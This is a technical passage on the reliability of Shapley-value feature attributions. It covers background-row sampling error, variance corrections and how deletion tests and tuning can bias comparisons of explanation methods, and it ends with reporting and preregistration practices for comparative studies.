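The first two variances add up to 520 millionths, 22.5 more than the total. The excess is the interaction between orders and references. How much an order favours "male" depends on the reference, so this part of the error appears whether we change the orders or the references. The interaction is small here, but it can be large with few references and few orders. An experiment that changes one source at a time, like the dual-seed protocol of Hwang and colleagues, cannot separate the interaction from the other errors, but a crossed design can.

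An experiment meant to vary one source of instability can also vary another unnoticed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) measured how often two features swap places in an importance ranking when a model is retrained. When each training run used its own split into training and test data, 37% of feature pairs were unstable, compared with 23% when all runs used the same split. The paper concludes that randomness in training accounts for about 63% of the instability and the choice of test data for the rest. But fixing the split also fixed the training data, so the share attributed to test data includes the effect of training on different rows. Separating the two effects would require training models on several sets of rows and explaining each model on several test sets.

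### Subtracting rerun variation

Repeated runs also make it possible to correct the measured distance between two methods. Suppose both estimators are unbiased and all runs are independent. Let $A$ and $A'$ be two runs with one background, and $B$ and $B'$ two runs with the other. The random errors average zero, so the cross terms vanish when we expand the squares:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A-B)^2\big]=(\phi^A-\phi^B)^2+\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B),\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(A-A')^2\big]=2\,\mathrm{Var}(A)$$

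The same holds for $B$. We can therefore estimate the squared difference between the targets by

$$\overline{(A-B)^2}-\tfrac12\,\overline{(A-A')^2}-\tfrac12\,\overline{(B-B')^2}$$

where the bars are averages over pairs of runs and, if we want an overall figure, over features and predictions. In words, we take the mean squared difference between the methods and subtract half the mean squared rerun difference of each method.

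In the product example with the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) and ten independent orders per run, the mean squared difference between the methods averages 1.5. Between two runs of the same method, it averages 0.8 for (0, 0) and 0.2 for (1, 0). Subtracting half of each, 0.4 and 0.1, from 1.5 gives the correct squared difference of 1.

If the targets are nearly equal, the estimate can fall below zero. Replacing negative values with zero before averaging over many predictions makes the average too large. The correction accounts only for what varies between reruns, so any bias remains.

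The correction fails with shared draws, because the two random errors are then correlated. In the same example, sharing the orders reduces the mean squared difference to 1.1, and subtracting 0.5 would give 0.6 instead of 1. A different formula works for both kinds of draws. We repeat the whole comparison with new draws and multiply the two differences:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A_1-B_1)(A_2-B_2)\big]=(\phi^A-\phi^B)^2$$

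The two comparisons are independent, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages, whatever the correlation within each comparison.

### Why absolute errors do not subtract

The DAG-SHAP paper attempts a similar correction. It measures each method's mean absolute error against benchmark attributions, then subtracts the mean absolute gap between two independent runs of that method and takes the absolute value of the result.

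Unlike squared errors, absolute errors do not separate into a target part and a random part. Suppose a method's target lies 3 above an exact benchmark and the random error is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The absolute error is 4 or 2, which averages 3, so the noise adds nothing. Two runs differ by 0 or 2, which averages 1, so the adjustment gives 2 instead of 3. With squared errors, the mean is 10, and subtracting 1, half the mean squared difference between runs, gives the correct 9. The adjustment to absolute errors can also leave a nonzero error when there is no true difference. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the mean absolute error is 0.80 and the mean absolute difference between runs is 1.13, so the adjusted error is 0.33 instead of 0.

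The table compares DAG-SHAP with its closest competitor in each of the paper's six settings. Each setting uses synthetic data, Adult census data, or data from a wage survey.

| Data and model | DAG-SHAP, unadjusted | DAG-SHAP, adjusted | Closest competitor, unadjusted | Closest competitor, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, neural network | 6.84 | 3.12 | 19.80 | 16.81 |
| Synthetic, XGBoost | 4.21 | 0.30 | 21.30 | 18.37 |
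| Census, neural network | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Census, XGBoost | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Wages, neural network | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Wages, XGBoost | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The adjustment can greatly exaggerate an advantage. For XGBoost on the synthetic data, the competitor's error is five times DAG-SHAP's before the adjustment and 62 times afterwards.

The figures are still useful as limits. Zero-mean random error cannot reduce a method's expected absolute error, and it can increase it by at most the expected gap between two runs. If the benchmark is exact, each method's error without noise therefore lies between its adjusted and unadjusted values. In all six settings, DAG-SHAP's upper limit is below its competitor's lower limit, so random error in the methods does not explain its advantage. The census results are the least secure, with margins of only about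 0.03. The benchmark attributions are probably sampled too, and rerunning the methods does not measure the benchmark's error.

### The prediction-neutral background

An analyst can also remove the random choice of background rows by using a fixed rule to select them. Hentschel proposes such a rule for the question of why a model gives a certain output instead of its average output, $f_0=\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. The prediction-neutral background is the distribution of inputs for which the model predicts the average:

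$$Q_N=P\big(X\mid f(X)=f_0\big)$$

Few rows have exactly this prediction, so the software approximates the distribution:

1. Calculate the prediction for every row of the data, and their average $f_0$.
2. Select the rows with predictions closest to $f_0$, for example the closest 100.
3. Move this window up or down the list of predictions, keeping its size fixed, until the average prediction in the window is as close to $f_0$ as possible.

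The full dataset has the same average prediction as the neutral background, but it includes rows with predictions far above and far below that average. In the neutral background, every reference is a real observation with a roughly average prediction. But once the software combines these references with features of the explained input, the combined inputs may have any prediction and may be unrealistic.

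Hentschel first tests the idea on the model $f=(x_1-1)^2+x_2$ with independent standard normal features, for which $f_0=2$. The model has no interactions, so changing the background shifts each feature's attribution by the same amount for every input, which lets us separate the target difference from the sampling error. Hentschel reports that switching from 100 random rows to the neutral background raises the average attribution of $x_1$ by 0.77 and lowers that of $x_2$ by 0.60. The averages reported for the neutral rows imply that switching from the full population would raise the first and lower the second by 0.56. The remaining changes, about 0.2 and 0.04, come from the particular 100 random rows. Both are within one standard error, which is $\sqrt{6/100}\approx0.24$ for $x_1$ and 0.10 for $x_2$.

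The second test used 1,797 64-pixel images of handwritten digits. Hentschel trained a neural network on 70% of them and explained its scores for all ten digits on the other 540 images, with KernelSHAP's default feature selection turned off. The experiment compared five backgrounds: a black image, the mean image, 100 random training images, 100 simulated images with nearly neutral predictions, and the 100 training images selected by the neutral rule.

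Hentschel isolated the effect of redrawing the background by fixing the training data, the network, the explained images, the coalition seed and the background size of 100. Only the random and simulated backgrounds can change under these conditions, and Hentschel drew each 1,000 times.

| Background | Distance from the neutral prediction | Change in attributions between redraws | Overlap of the ten leading pixels |
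|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 2.13 | 0% | 100% |
| Mean image | 0.83 | 0% | 100% |
| 100 random images | 0.27 | 9.8% | 92% |
| 100 simulated neutral images | 0.28 | 7.2% | 93% |
| 100 observed neutral images | 0.16 | 0% | 100% |

The change is the root-mean-square difference between explanations, relative to the typical size of an attribution. Explanations from two random backgrounds differed by 9.8% and shared about 92% of their ten leading pixels. Only the choice of rows changed, so this difference measures the error from that choice. Because the two explanations are independent, each lies about $9.8\%/\sqrt2\approx7\%$ from the average explanation over random backgrounds. A difference of 7% between one random-background explanation and one neutral explanation could therefore come from sampling alone. Hentschel reports the average size of the attributions for each background but not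 the distance between the random-background and neutral explanations, so the experiment does not show how much the neutral background changes the explanations of the digits.

The neutral background has zero variation by construction. The black image and the mean image also score zero, although their predictions are the furthest from neutral. The first 100 rows of the training file, or a random sample drawn once and saved, would score zero too. Zero variation means that two analysts with the same data and model will get the same explanation. This is useful in practice, but it is not evidence that the background is the right one for the question or that the attributions are close to their target.

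The fixed coalition seed also hides sampling error. With 64 pixels, KernelSHAP can evaluate only a tiny fraction of the coalitions, and every run with the neutral background evaluates the same ones. A different seed would change the explanation. Retraining the network would also change which images are neutral, whereas an analyst could keep using the same random images. Hentschel acknowledges that the method removes only the variation from drawing the background and is deterministic only for a given training sample and model.

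A fair comparison would measure how far each background's attributions are from their own target. For random images, the target is the explanation against all the training images, and the 7% estimates the error from using only 100. For the neutral background, the target is $Q_N$. The 100 images selected for it are about 8% of the training set, so some may have predictions far from the average. An analyst could estimate the resulting error by resampling the training images, selecting a new neutral background from each resample, and explaining the same predictions with the same network. Varying the size of the window would show whether the attributions also shift systematically as the window includes images that are less neutral.

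## Why tests of explanation quality can favour one background

Even when two sets of attributions match their targets exactly, an analyst may want to know which background gives the better explanation. Researchers often try to answer this with a deletion test:

1. Rank the features by their attributions.
2. Replace the value of the highest-ranked feature and record the model's output.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until no original values remain.
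4. Add up the recorded outputs. A lower total counts as better, because it means that the output fell early.

An insertion test starts with every value replaced and restores the highest-ranked features first, so a higher total counts as better. For images, the deletion test is also called pixel flipping.

The replacement values are themselves a background. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, point out that each recorded output is the value of a coalition. If $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_d$ are the features from highest- to lowest-ranked, and $v_q$ is the value function with the replacement values $q$ as its background, then

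$$\text{Deletion}=\sum_{k=1}^{d}v_q\big(D\setminus\{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k\}\big),\qquad \text{Insertion}=\sum_{k=1}^{d}v_q\big(\{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k\}\big)$$

A test that compares two backgrounds therefore involves a third, which may be the same as one of the two.

### Two exact explanations and two deletion tests

The model $f=x_1+x_2$ outputs 5 at the input (3, 2). The exact attributions are (3, 2) against the baseline (0, 0) and (1, 2) against the baseline (2, 0), so the first explanation ranks $x_1$ highest and the second ranks $x_2$ highest. The table shows how far the output drops when the test replaces each explanation's top feature.

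| Replacement values | Drop for the explanation with baseline (0, 0) | Drop for the explanation with baseline (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| (2, 0) | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

Each explanation scores better on the test that uses its own baseline, and the same is true of the insertion test. Neither explanation contains error, so the differences in score come only from the choice of replacement values.

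If a model adds up separate effects of its features, replacing a feature lowers the output by exactly that feature's attribution, measured against the replacement values. Deleting features in the order ranked by the explanation that uses those values as its baseline therefore removes the features with the largest drops first, and no other order gives a lower total output over the deletion steps. This is not guaranteed when features interact.

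Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, study linear models with coefficients $w_i$. If the test replaces values with zero, the best order ranks the features by $x_iw_i$, as Integrated Gradients does with a zero baseline. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each value, the best order depends only on the coefficients. Picard and colleagues conclude that ranking by the plain gradient then gives the best (lowest) deletion score, but this has the sign wrong. The noise is positive on average, so it raises the output wherever the coefficient is positive, and ranking by gradient gives the highest score. Their conclusion would hold for noise between −1 and 0. With either sign of noise, the best order differs from the one for zero replacement, even for a linear model.

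### Experiments that change the replacement rule

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compared three explanation methods for a network that recognises handwritten digits: KernelSHAP; Saliency, which uses the gradient at the input; and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network. When the deletion test replaced pixels with random noise, Saliency had the best (lowest) score, 20.2, followed by KernelSHAP with 23.9 and LRP with 25.2. When the test blurred the pixels instead, LRP was best with 19.3, followed by Saliency with 23.0 and KernelSHAP with 24.9.

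They also searched 18 combinations of replacement rule, step size and normalisation for settings that favoured a chosen method. On a dataset of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods rank first. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Saliency still ranked first in the comparisons they report.

Blücher and colleagues ran deletion tests on 100 ImageNet photographs in 40 setups, combining five replacement rules, four numbers of image segments and two networks. The setups produced 17 different rankings of the explanation methods. Deleting the lowest-ranked segments first, which should keep the network's output high for as long as possible, produced 23 different rankings. The network and the segments also varied, so the replacement rule does not account for all of this disagreement. But in one example, Integrated Gradients ranked first among three methods when patches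 from training images replaced the deleted segments, and last when a generative model filled them in.

Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 methods with 11 replacement rules, including noise, constant colours, local averages and changes to the image's frequencies. The deletion rankings again depended heavily on the rule. The insertion rankings for their main network, a ResNet50, were much more stable, but this is weak evidence of quality. About 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, judged by distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. An insertion test starts from an image with no original content, so it favours the explanation that returns the network to familiar inputs fastest.

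Such unfamiliar images make any drop in output hard to interpret. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that the drop can come from the removed information or from the isolation of the remaining pixels. Replacement can also remove too little information. Filling each segment with its own average colour hides less from the model than using one colour everywhere, according to *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020), and the problem grows with the number of segments.

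Realistic replacements do not solve this. Picard and colleagues describe a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation ranks the snow highest, so the test deletes the snow first. But a generative model fills the gap with more snow, so the output hardly changes and the correct explanation gets a poor score.

### Crossing the background with the replacement rule

The most direct evidence on backgrounds comes from Blücher and colleagues, who computed Shapley values with four backgrounds and tested each with the same four rules. They filled image segments with the dataset's average colour, content from random training images, colours from the same image, or content inpainted from the surrounding pixels.

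They scored each explanation by its symmetric relevance gain. This is the average output when the test deletes the lowest-ranked segments first, minus the average output when it deletes the highest-ranked first. A random ranking scores zero on average, and higher scores are better. The table shows, in thousandths, how far each background scored below the one that matched the test.

| Background of the Shapley values | Test with average colour | Test with training images | Test with image colours | Test with inpainting |
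|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0 | 65.2 | 6.6 | 70.1 |
| Training images | 1.0 | 0 | −1.5 | 47.6 |
| Image colours | 10.6 | 60.9 | 0 | 62.1 |
| Inpainting | 43.5 | 72.4 | 35.8 | 0 |

In three of the four tests, the background that scored best was the one the test itself used. In the fourth, that background fell short of the best score by only 0.0015. Inpainting scored best by a wide margin in the test that used inpainting, and worst in the other three. A researcher who used inpainting in both the explanation and the test would have concluded that it was clearly the best background.

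Blücher and colleagues find the experiment reassuring because Shapley values still scored better than other methods even with the worst mismatch. In the inpainting test, Shapley values scored 0.47 with the matching background and 0.40 with the average colour, while LRP, the best of the other methods, scored 0.35. This supports using such tests to compare Shapley values with LRP, but it doesn't support using them to compare two backgrounds for Shapley values, because the effect of matching can be as large as the difference under study.

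The same table allows a fairer comparison of two backgrounds if we use only the tests that match neither. These tests all give the same order, with training images best, followed by image colours, average colour and inpainting. However, they are not perfectly neutral. Average colour and image colours both fill segments with a flat colour, so a test that uses one may favour the other.

### What average scores can hide

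Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, gave early evidence that individual explanations can depend on settings more than average scores show. They explained the predictions of four image classifiers for 1,735 ImageNet photographs, changing one setting at a time. They scored each explanation with deletion and insertion tests that used zeros, and by how well it located the main object.

Many individual explanations and their scores changed visibly, but the averages over all photographs often changed much less. If a new random seed improves the explanation of one photograph and worsens that of another, the two changes cancel in the average. If the seed's effects are independent between photographs, averaging over 1,735 photographs shrinks the overall effect by a factor of $\sqrt{1735}\approx42$.

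In their comparison of settings for LIME, changing the number of image segments moved the average insertion score 130 times as much as changing the random seed. The cancellation could explain much of that ratio. If the number of segments affects every photograph equally while the seed effects are independent, the ratio for a single photograph is only about 3.

One of the settings studied, the blur radius in Meaningful Perturbation, determines a background. This method looks for the smallest region whose blurring removes the prediction. Changing the radius moved the average insertion score 16.6 times as much as changing the random seed did, so its effect did not cancel out in the average.

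The later benchmarks show that averages can also depend strongly on the settings of the test itself. Bansal and colleagues could not have observed this because they always used zeros as the replacement. A stable average is therefore no evidence that individual explanations are stable or that another replacement rule would give the same winner.

### Unequal tuning

A ranking can also favour the method that received more tuning. Suppose two methods are equally good, and every score contains independent random error from the same distribution. An analyst tries ten settings of one method and reports the best score, but runs the other method once with its defaults. All 11 scores are equally likely to be the highest, so the tuned method has a 10/11 (91%) chance of winning. If the errors are normally distributed, its average lead is about 1.5 standard deviations of the error.

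Choosing the settings on one set of predictions and comparing the methods on another removes the part of this advantage that is due to luck. One method can still perform better because its settings really are better, for example when one of two baselines is given more integration steps.

New methods often have extra settings. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) replaces the straight line from baseline to input with a path that depends on the model. The user can force this path to meet the straight line at any number of points, called anchors. With many anchors, the method approaches ordinary Integrated Gradients. If an analyst tries a wide range of anchor counts and picks the one that scores best on the test data, the new method can hardly score worse than the old one, even if the new path has no general advantage.

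Aghababaei and colleagues used their word-removal tests both to choose settings for Integrated Gradients and to compare it with other methods. Using the same tests for both can favour Integrated Gradients unless they chose from as many settings for each of the other methods.

Tuning the test for one method has a similar effect. On the handwritten digits, Wickstrøm and colleagues lowered LRP's deletion score from 25.2 to 7.9 by choosing favourable test settings. Settings chosen for Saliency lowered its score from 20.2 to 6.8. Comparing LRP's tuned score with Saliency's original one would therefore make LRP look much better, although Saliency does slightly better when both are tuned. Part of both improvements is probably just a change of scale, because larger steps leave fewer outputs to add up.

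Picard and colleagues ran every method with its default settings, which prevents selective tuning. But the defaults may suit some methods better than others. The comparison then shows which implementation works best without adjustment, and that implementation may not use the best background.

Some methods also include processing steps that would improve other methods. RISE, for example, perturbs images with smooth-edged masks. *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (2024) treats this smoothing as a separate component and applies it to other methods. A comparison of backgrounds should use the same smoothing and segments for every background.

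### Remedies and their limits

Testing every explanation with several replacement rules makes it harder to favour one background, deliberately or by accident. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose averaging each method's rank over all reasonable test settings. In their experiments, Saliency had the worst average rank over the four datasets, although it had won on three of them with the standard settings.

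The average still depends on which rules the analyst includes. In the two-feature example, the replacement values (0, 0) and (2, 0) give each explanation one win. Adding (0.5, 0) gives the zero-baseline explanation a second win, because replacing $x_1$ then lowers the output by 2.5 and replacing $x_2$ lowers it by 2. Adding (1.5, 0) instead gives the second win to the other explanation. Average ranks also depend on which methods are compared, and each added rule requires more computation.

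Some replacement rules destroy the prediction faster than others, whatever the order of deletion. The symmetric relevance gain removes this common effect by subtracting one deletion curve from the other. Across the 40 setups that Blücher and colleagues tested, this score produced only seven rankings, which differed mainly among neighbouring and low-ranked methods. But Picard and colleagues found that the score still depended on the replacement rule when they used rules that remove more information.

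The two-feature example shows that subtraction cannot remove the advantage of a matching baseline. When the test replaces deleted features with zeros, deleting the zero-baseline explanation's top feature leaves an output of 2 and deleting its bottom feature leaves 3, a gain of 1. The other explanation has a gain of −1. When the replacement is (2, 0), the zero-baseline explanation has a gain of −1 and the other has a gain of 1.

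Picard and colleagues propose a new replacement image for each network, designed to bring the values entering the network's last layer as close to zero as possible. In their experiments, this image balanced removing information and staying close to familiar images better than the existing rules did. The search for the image may not find the best solution. The image is also a baseline itself, so a test that uses it can favour explanations computed against it.

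Retraining on images with missing content makes such images familiar to the model. In the ROAR protocol, researchers delete the highest-ranked pixels from the data and train a new model after each round of deletion. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) identify two weaknesses: each explanation method is tested on a different model, and the shape of the deleted area can reveal what the image showed. Retraining can also stop the test from measuring what the original model relied on. If two features carry the same information, a new model can use one in place of the other, so deleting a feature that the original model relied on may have no effect.

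Their own test avoids the first two problems by fine-tuning a single model on images, half of which are missing a random patch. It then deletes one of 16 patches at a time and checks whether deleting the patches with the largest attributions causes the largest drops. The choice of replacement barely affected the rankings. Rankings from zeros and random noise had a correlation of 0.99, and those from zeros and blur had a correlation of 0.96. A baseline that matched the replacement did not always do best, since Integrated Gradients did better with uniformly random pixels than with zeros even though the test used zeros.

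This is the best evidence that a test can be made less dependent on its replacement values, but a correlation across many methods is weak evidence about any particular pair. With 20 methods, the correlation can be 0.99 even if six pairs of neighbours in the ranking swap places, and two backgrounds for the same method may well be neighbours. The test also covers only single patches, so it misses effects that appear when several are absent. Finally, it evaluates explanations of the fine-tuned model, which is similar but not identical to the original. The two models' probabilities for the correct class differed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.13 between two different network designs.

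Synthetic data allow cleaner deletions. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created *FunnyBirds*, a set of artificial bird images from which researchers can remove a single part, such as the beak, without leaving a hole. The results may not carry over to real images. In the 2024 benchmark, a black baseline did better than a uniformly random one on the artificial birds but worse on photographs.

Knowing exactly how a model works does not determine which background to use, as the two-feature example shows. Researchers can use a synthetic model to measure how accurate an estimator is for each background, provided they calculate the correct answer separately for each one.

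An analyst can choose between the targets by matching the test to the user's question. If the user asks why the output is 5 instead of the 2 that the model gives for (2, 0), then (2, 0) supplies the right replacement values. For an additive model, however, no explanation can score better on that test than the one with (2, 0) as its baseline, so its score provides no evidence beyond the choice of question. A test based on a separate outcome is more informative. The evaluation of Counterfactual SHAP, for example, measures how easily a decision can be reversed. Such a test can show that a background serves one purpose well, but the result depends on how realistically the test models what users can change, and it does not show whether the background suits an auditor who wants to know whether the model discriminates.

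## What a comparative study needs to report

A study must describe both its definitions and its computation for readers to be able to tell whether a reported difference comes from the backgrounds. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for attribution studies as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Pliatsika designed the Shapley Card, an eight-row form that accompanies a single explanation.

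### The ten-item checklist and the Shapley Card

The table matches the checklist to the card and shows which items fix the definition and which fix the implementation.

| Checklist item | Closest rows of the card | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| R1. Model and the output explained | Model, explicand (the input explained), target | Definition |
| R2. Features, their grouping and display | Attributes | Definition, apart from the display |
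| R3. Baseline or reference distribution, number of samples | Reference | Definition, but the number of samples is implementation |
| R4. Value function | Assumptions | Definition |
| R5. Path or coalition strategy, with its budget | Other | Definition for the path, implementation for the rest |
| R6. Axioms satisfied | None | Neither (follows from the definition) |
| R7. Approximation, seeds and uncertainty | Other | Implementation |
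| R8. Sanity checks | None | Neither (evidence of quality) |
| R9. Faithfulness and stability scores | None | Neither (evidence of quality) |
| R10. Known failure modes | None | Neither (a warning to readers) |

Unlike the checklist, the card also has a row for the intended context, which records why someone made the explanation. The sanity checks in R8 test whether the explanation changes when researchers randomise the model's weights or its training labels.

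Both proposals cover the definition well, including the easily overlooked output scale. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) is a good example of how to handle this scale. It explains the log-odds for logistic regression, the raw score for boosted trees and the output before conversion to probabilities for a neural network, and it compares explanations only within the same scale. The scale matters because an attribution of 0.5 in log-odds can raise a probability of 50% to 62%, but a probability of 5% to only 8%.

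### Gaps in a comparison of backgrounds

The implementation gets less space. On the Shapley Card, it shares the row "Other" with the approximation error. Pliatsika insists that recipients must learn the expected error, but this row contains only a dash in the filled-in examples. A footnote elsewhere mentions that the calculation used the whole background instead of a sample, which a reader comparing two cards would want to know.

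The identities of the background rows are also missing. In one of Pliatsika's case studies, explanations of the same handwritten digits highlighted different pixels when computed with two random backgrounds of 100 images. If both cards described the background as "100 random test images", they would be identical and wouldn't show why the explanations differ.

Sarpong and Commey ask for variance estimates and convergence checks "where feasible", but one of their worked examples overlooks the error from sampling background rows. It uses TreeSHAP to explain a credit-risk model, with 1,000 samples from the training distribution as the background, and reports "no sampling error". This is true of the attributions against those 1,000 rows, but as estimates for the whole training distribution they still have a standard error. For a feature whose attribution has a standard deviation of 0.05 across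 references, it would be about 0.0016. Their Integrated Gradients example is better because it reports the achieved error, which is below 1% with 200 steps when compared with a calculation using 2,000.

The stability scores in R9 do not fill the gap, because they mostly measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A method can score well on them and still give a different answer on every rerun. R7 covers seeds, but a study can list the seeds for each background without making clear whether the two calculations used the same feature orders. Readers need to know this to choose the right formula for the standard error of the difference.

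Sarpong and Commey also propose a protocol for finding out why two methods disagree. The analyst checks that both explain the same output with the same features, compares their value functions and baselines, and measures each method's error against a calculation with a larger budget. The disagreement counts as substantive only if everything matches. A study of backgrounds varies the baselines on purpose, so it must adapt this rule to require that everything except the background match. The calculation with the larger budget must also use more background rows, because extra coalitions cannot reveal an unlucky choice of rows.

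Neither proposal has an entry for the software version, although updates can change the results. The default seed in shapr, an R package for Shapley values, changed from 1 to none. An analyst using the old default would have found no variation between reruns. ModelOriented's release notes for the R package *kernelshap* list corrections to its regression weights and its random selection of background rows.

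Defaults can also make a correct description ambiguous. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026) explains a model of the unwanted signal in a Hubble Space Telescope camera, using SHAP's permutation algorithm with a background of 250 random observations. It reports that adding more rows did not improve convergence. If SHAP's default limit of 100 rows applied, adding more could not have helped. But the paper also reports that larger backgrounds took considerably more computation, which suggests that the limit did not apply. A study can remove this doubt by reporting how many background rows the model processed as well as how many the analyst supplied.

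### A sample report

*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes a card with a descriptive part and a quantitative part, and the same division works for a comparison. The example study below and all its figures are invented.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Do attributions for refused applicants change if the background is accepted applicants instead of all applicants? |
| Model and output | Neural network with 16 features; predicted probability of default |
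| Predictions | 200 refused applicants, chosen at random from the test data |
| Background A | All 36,000 applicants from 2025 |
| Background B | The 21,600 accepted applicants among them |
| Background rows | 200 random rows per background in each of five runs; row numbers published before the first run |
| Value function | Marginal |
| Estimator | Permutation sampling, 10 forward-and-reverse pairs of feature orders |
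| Software | The lender's own code, version 1.3; uses every row supplied and has no feature selection |
| Budget | 340 coalitions × 200 rows = 68,000 model evaluations per explanation, 136 million in total |
| Seeds | Rows of A: 11–15; rows of B: 21–25; orders: 31–35, with the same saved orders for both backgrounds |
| Convergence check | For 20 applicants, doubling both rows and orders cut the standard deviation of the difference from 0.0050 to 0.0036 (square-root rule: 0.0035) |

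The results for one applicant, with a predicted probability of 0.31, might look like this (also invented):

| Feature | Against all | Against accepted | Difference | Standard deviation of the difference between runs | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.006 | 0.023 to 0.037 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.020 to 0.030 |
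| Missed payments | 0.070 | 0.073 | 0.003 | 0.005 | −0.003 to 0.009 |
| Other 13 features | 0.030 | 0.052 | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.013 to 0.031 |

Each run uses new rows and orders, so the standard deviation covers both kinds of sampling error. The intervals are for the average of the five runs. The background clearly matters for income and the debt-to-income ratio, while the difference for missed payments could be noise. A reader can also check completeness, because the attributions sum to 0.17 and 0.25 and the average predictions in the two backgrounds are 0.14 and 0.06.

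The leading feature changes from missed payments to the debt-to-income ratio, but the table does not show how reliable this change is. To show that, the study would have to report how often each feature came first under each background. Hwang and colleagues give a template for such a report, which includes the median and range of each feature's attributions, its range of ranks, and how often it reached the top three.

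A refused applicant could do little with these tables. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes cards for people without technical training. Its example card for SHAP is for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. The card plots the attributions of a patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, and shows how much the prediction could change if only one feature, such as age, changed. The plot shows whether similar patients have similar attributions, but it can't replace reruns. If all 50 calculations use the same background rows, they share much of their sampling error, so the neighbours' attributions can agree closely and still all be too high.

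### Choosing the background rows in advance

An analyst who redraws the background until the result looks sensible can mislead readers without meaning to. Suppose two backgrounds have identical targets and the analyst compares them ten times, with new rows each time. The chance that at least one comparison shows a difference significant at the 5% level is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

Psychologists have addressed the same problem with preregistration, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans before running an experiment. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) reports that several machine-learning workshops have accepted only preregistered studies, though even psychologists debate whether the practice suits computational research. It adds that a plan can specify a selection method instead of the final choice. For a background, the plan would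 give the population and the sampling rule. Listing the row numbers is safer still, because the same random seed can select different rows in different software versions.

Publishing the rows afterwards is an alternative to fixing them in advance. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that open data, open code and robustness analyses can rule out selective reporting without preregistration. With the rows and the code, other researchers can repeat the comparison, and with the full dataset they can also try fresh rows. A lender usually cannot publish its applicants' data, so fixing the rows in advance is more practical. The lender can give an outside party the list of row numbers before the first run. Earlier work cited by *RelShap* shows that selective sampling of the background can mislead an audit.

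Fixing the rows prevents selection, but a single sample may still be unrepresentative by chance. The analyst should therefore fix several samples and report the results for all of them.

### The cost of repeated runs

One could object that this multiplies the computation. Hwang and colleagues' calculation for 9,000 borrowers took 24 hours, so five runs for each of two backgrounds would take ten days.

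An analyst can avoid part of this computation by splitting the background rows among the runs. Five runs, each with 20 different rows, need as many model evaluations as one run with 100. If the software evaluates every coalition, as it can here, the average of the five explanations is exactly the explanation for all 100 rows, and the spread between them gives its standard error. This standard error is less certain because it comes from only five values, so a 95% interval extends 2.8 standard errors on either side instead of 2.0.

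A pilot study of 200 randomly chosen predictions reduces the computing time further. At the same speed, each run takes about 32 minutes, so five runs for each of two backgrounds take a little over five hours. Five runs of a single prediction determine its standard deviation only to within about 35%. Pooling 200 predictions can reduce that uncertainty to 2.5% if their errors are independent. If all the predictions in a run share the same background rows, one unusual set of rows affects them all, and the pooled estimate may be little better than one from a single prediction. Drawing new rows for each prediction avoids this problem without any extra model evaluations.

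If the rerun variation in the pilot is small compared with the differences of interest, a single run is enough for each of the other 8,800 predictions. If not, the analyst can use the square-root rule to estimate how many more rows the study needs. A pilot measures typical variation and can miss unusual cases, like the German Credit applicant whose leading features changed from run to run. When someone disputes an individual decision, the lender should rerun the explanation for that decision. At about ten seconds per run, five runs for each background take less than two minutes.

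### Confounds that remain after disclosure

Reporting a confound does not remove it. If a study reports that it used KernelSHAP for one background and Permutation SHAP for the other, readers know that the estimators may have contributed to the difference, but they cannot tell by how much.

Pliatsika's filled-in cards illustrate this with two explanations of why a woman failed an audition for a simulated survival show. Contestants have a muscle mass, height and gender, and the outcome is "no", "maybe" or "yes". The first explanation uses the whole population as references and explains the outcome itself. The second uses contestants who received "maybe" and explains whether the outcome is "maybe". Muscle mass is the most important feature in the first explanation but contributes nothing in the second, where gender is the main reason. Readers can tell from the cards that both the references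 and the explained outcome changed, but not which change made muscle mass irrelevant.

We can tell from the simulation's rules that changing the references is enough to make muscle mass irrelevant here. Everyone who received "maybe" has a muscle mass between 50 and 100, and so does this woman, with 91. Replacing her muscle mass with theirs never changes the outcome, so its attribution is zero for either version of the outcome. With real data, the analyst wouldn't know the rules and would have to compute the missing combinations: the original outcome with the new references, and the new outcome with the original references.
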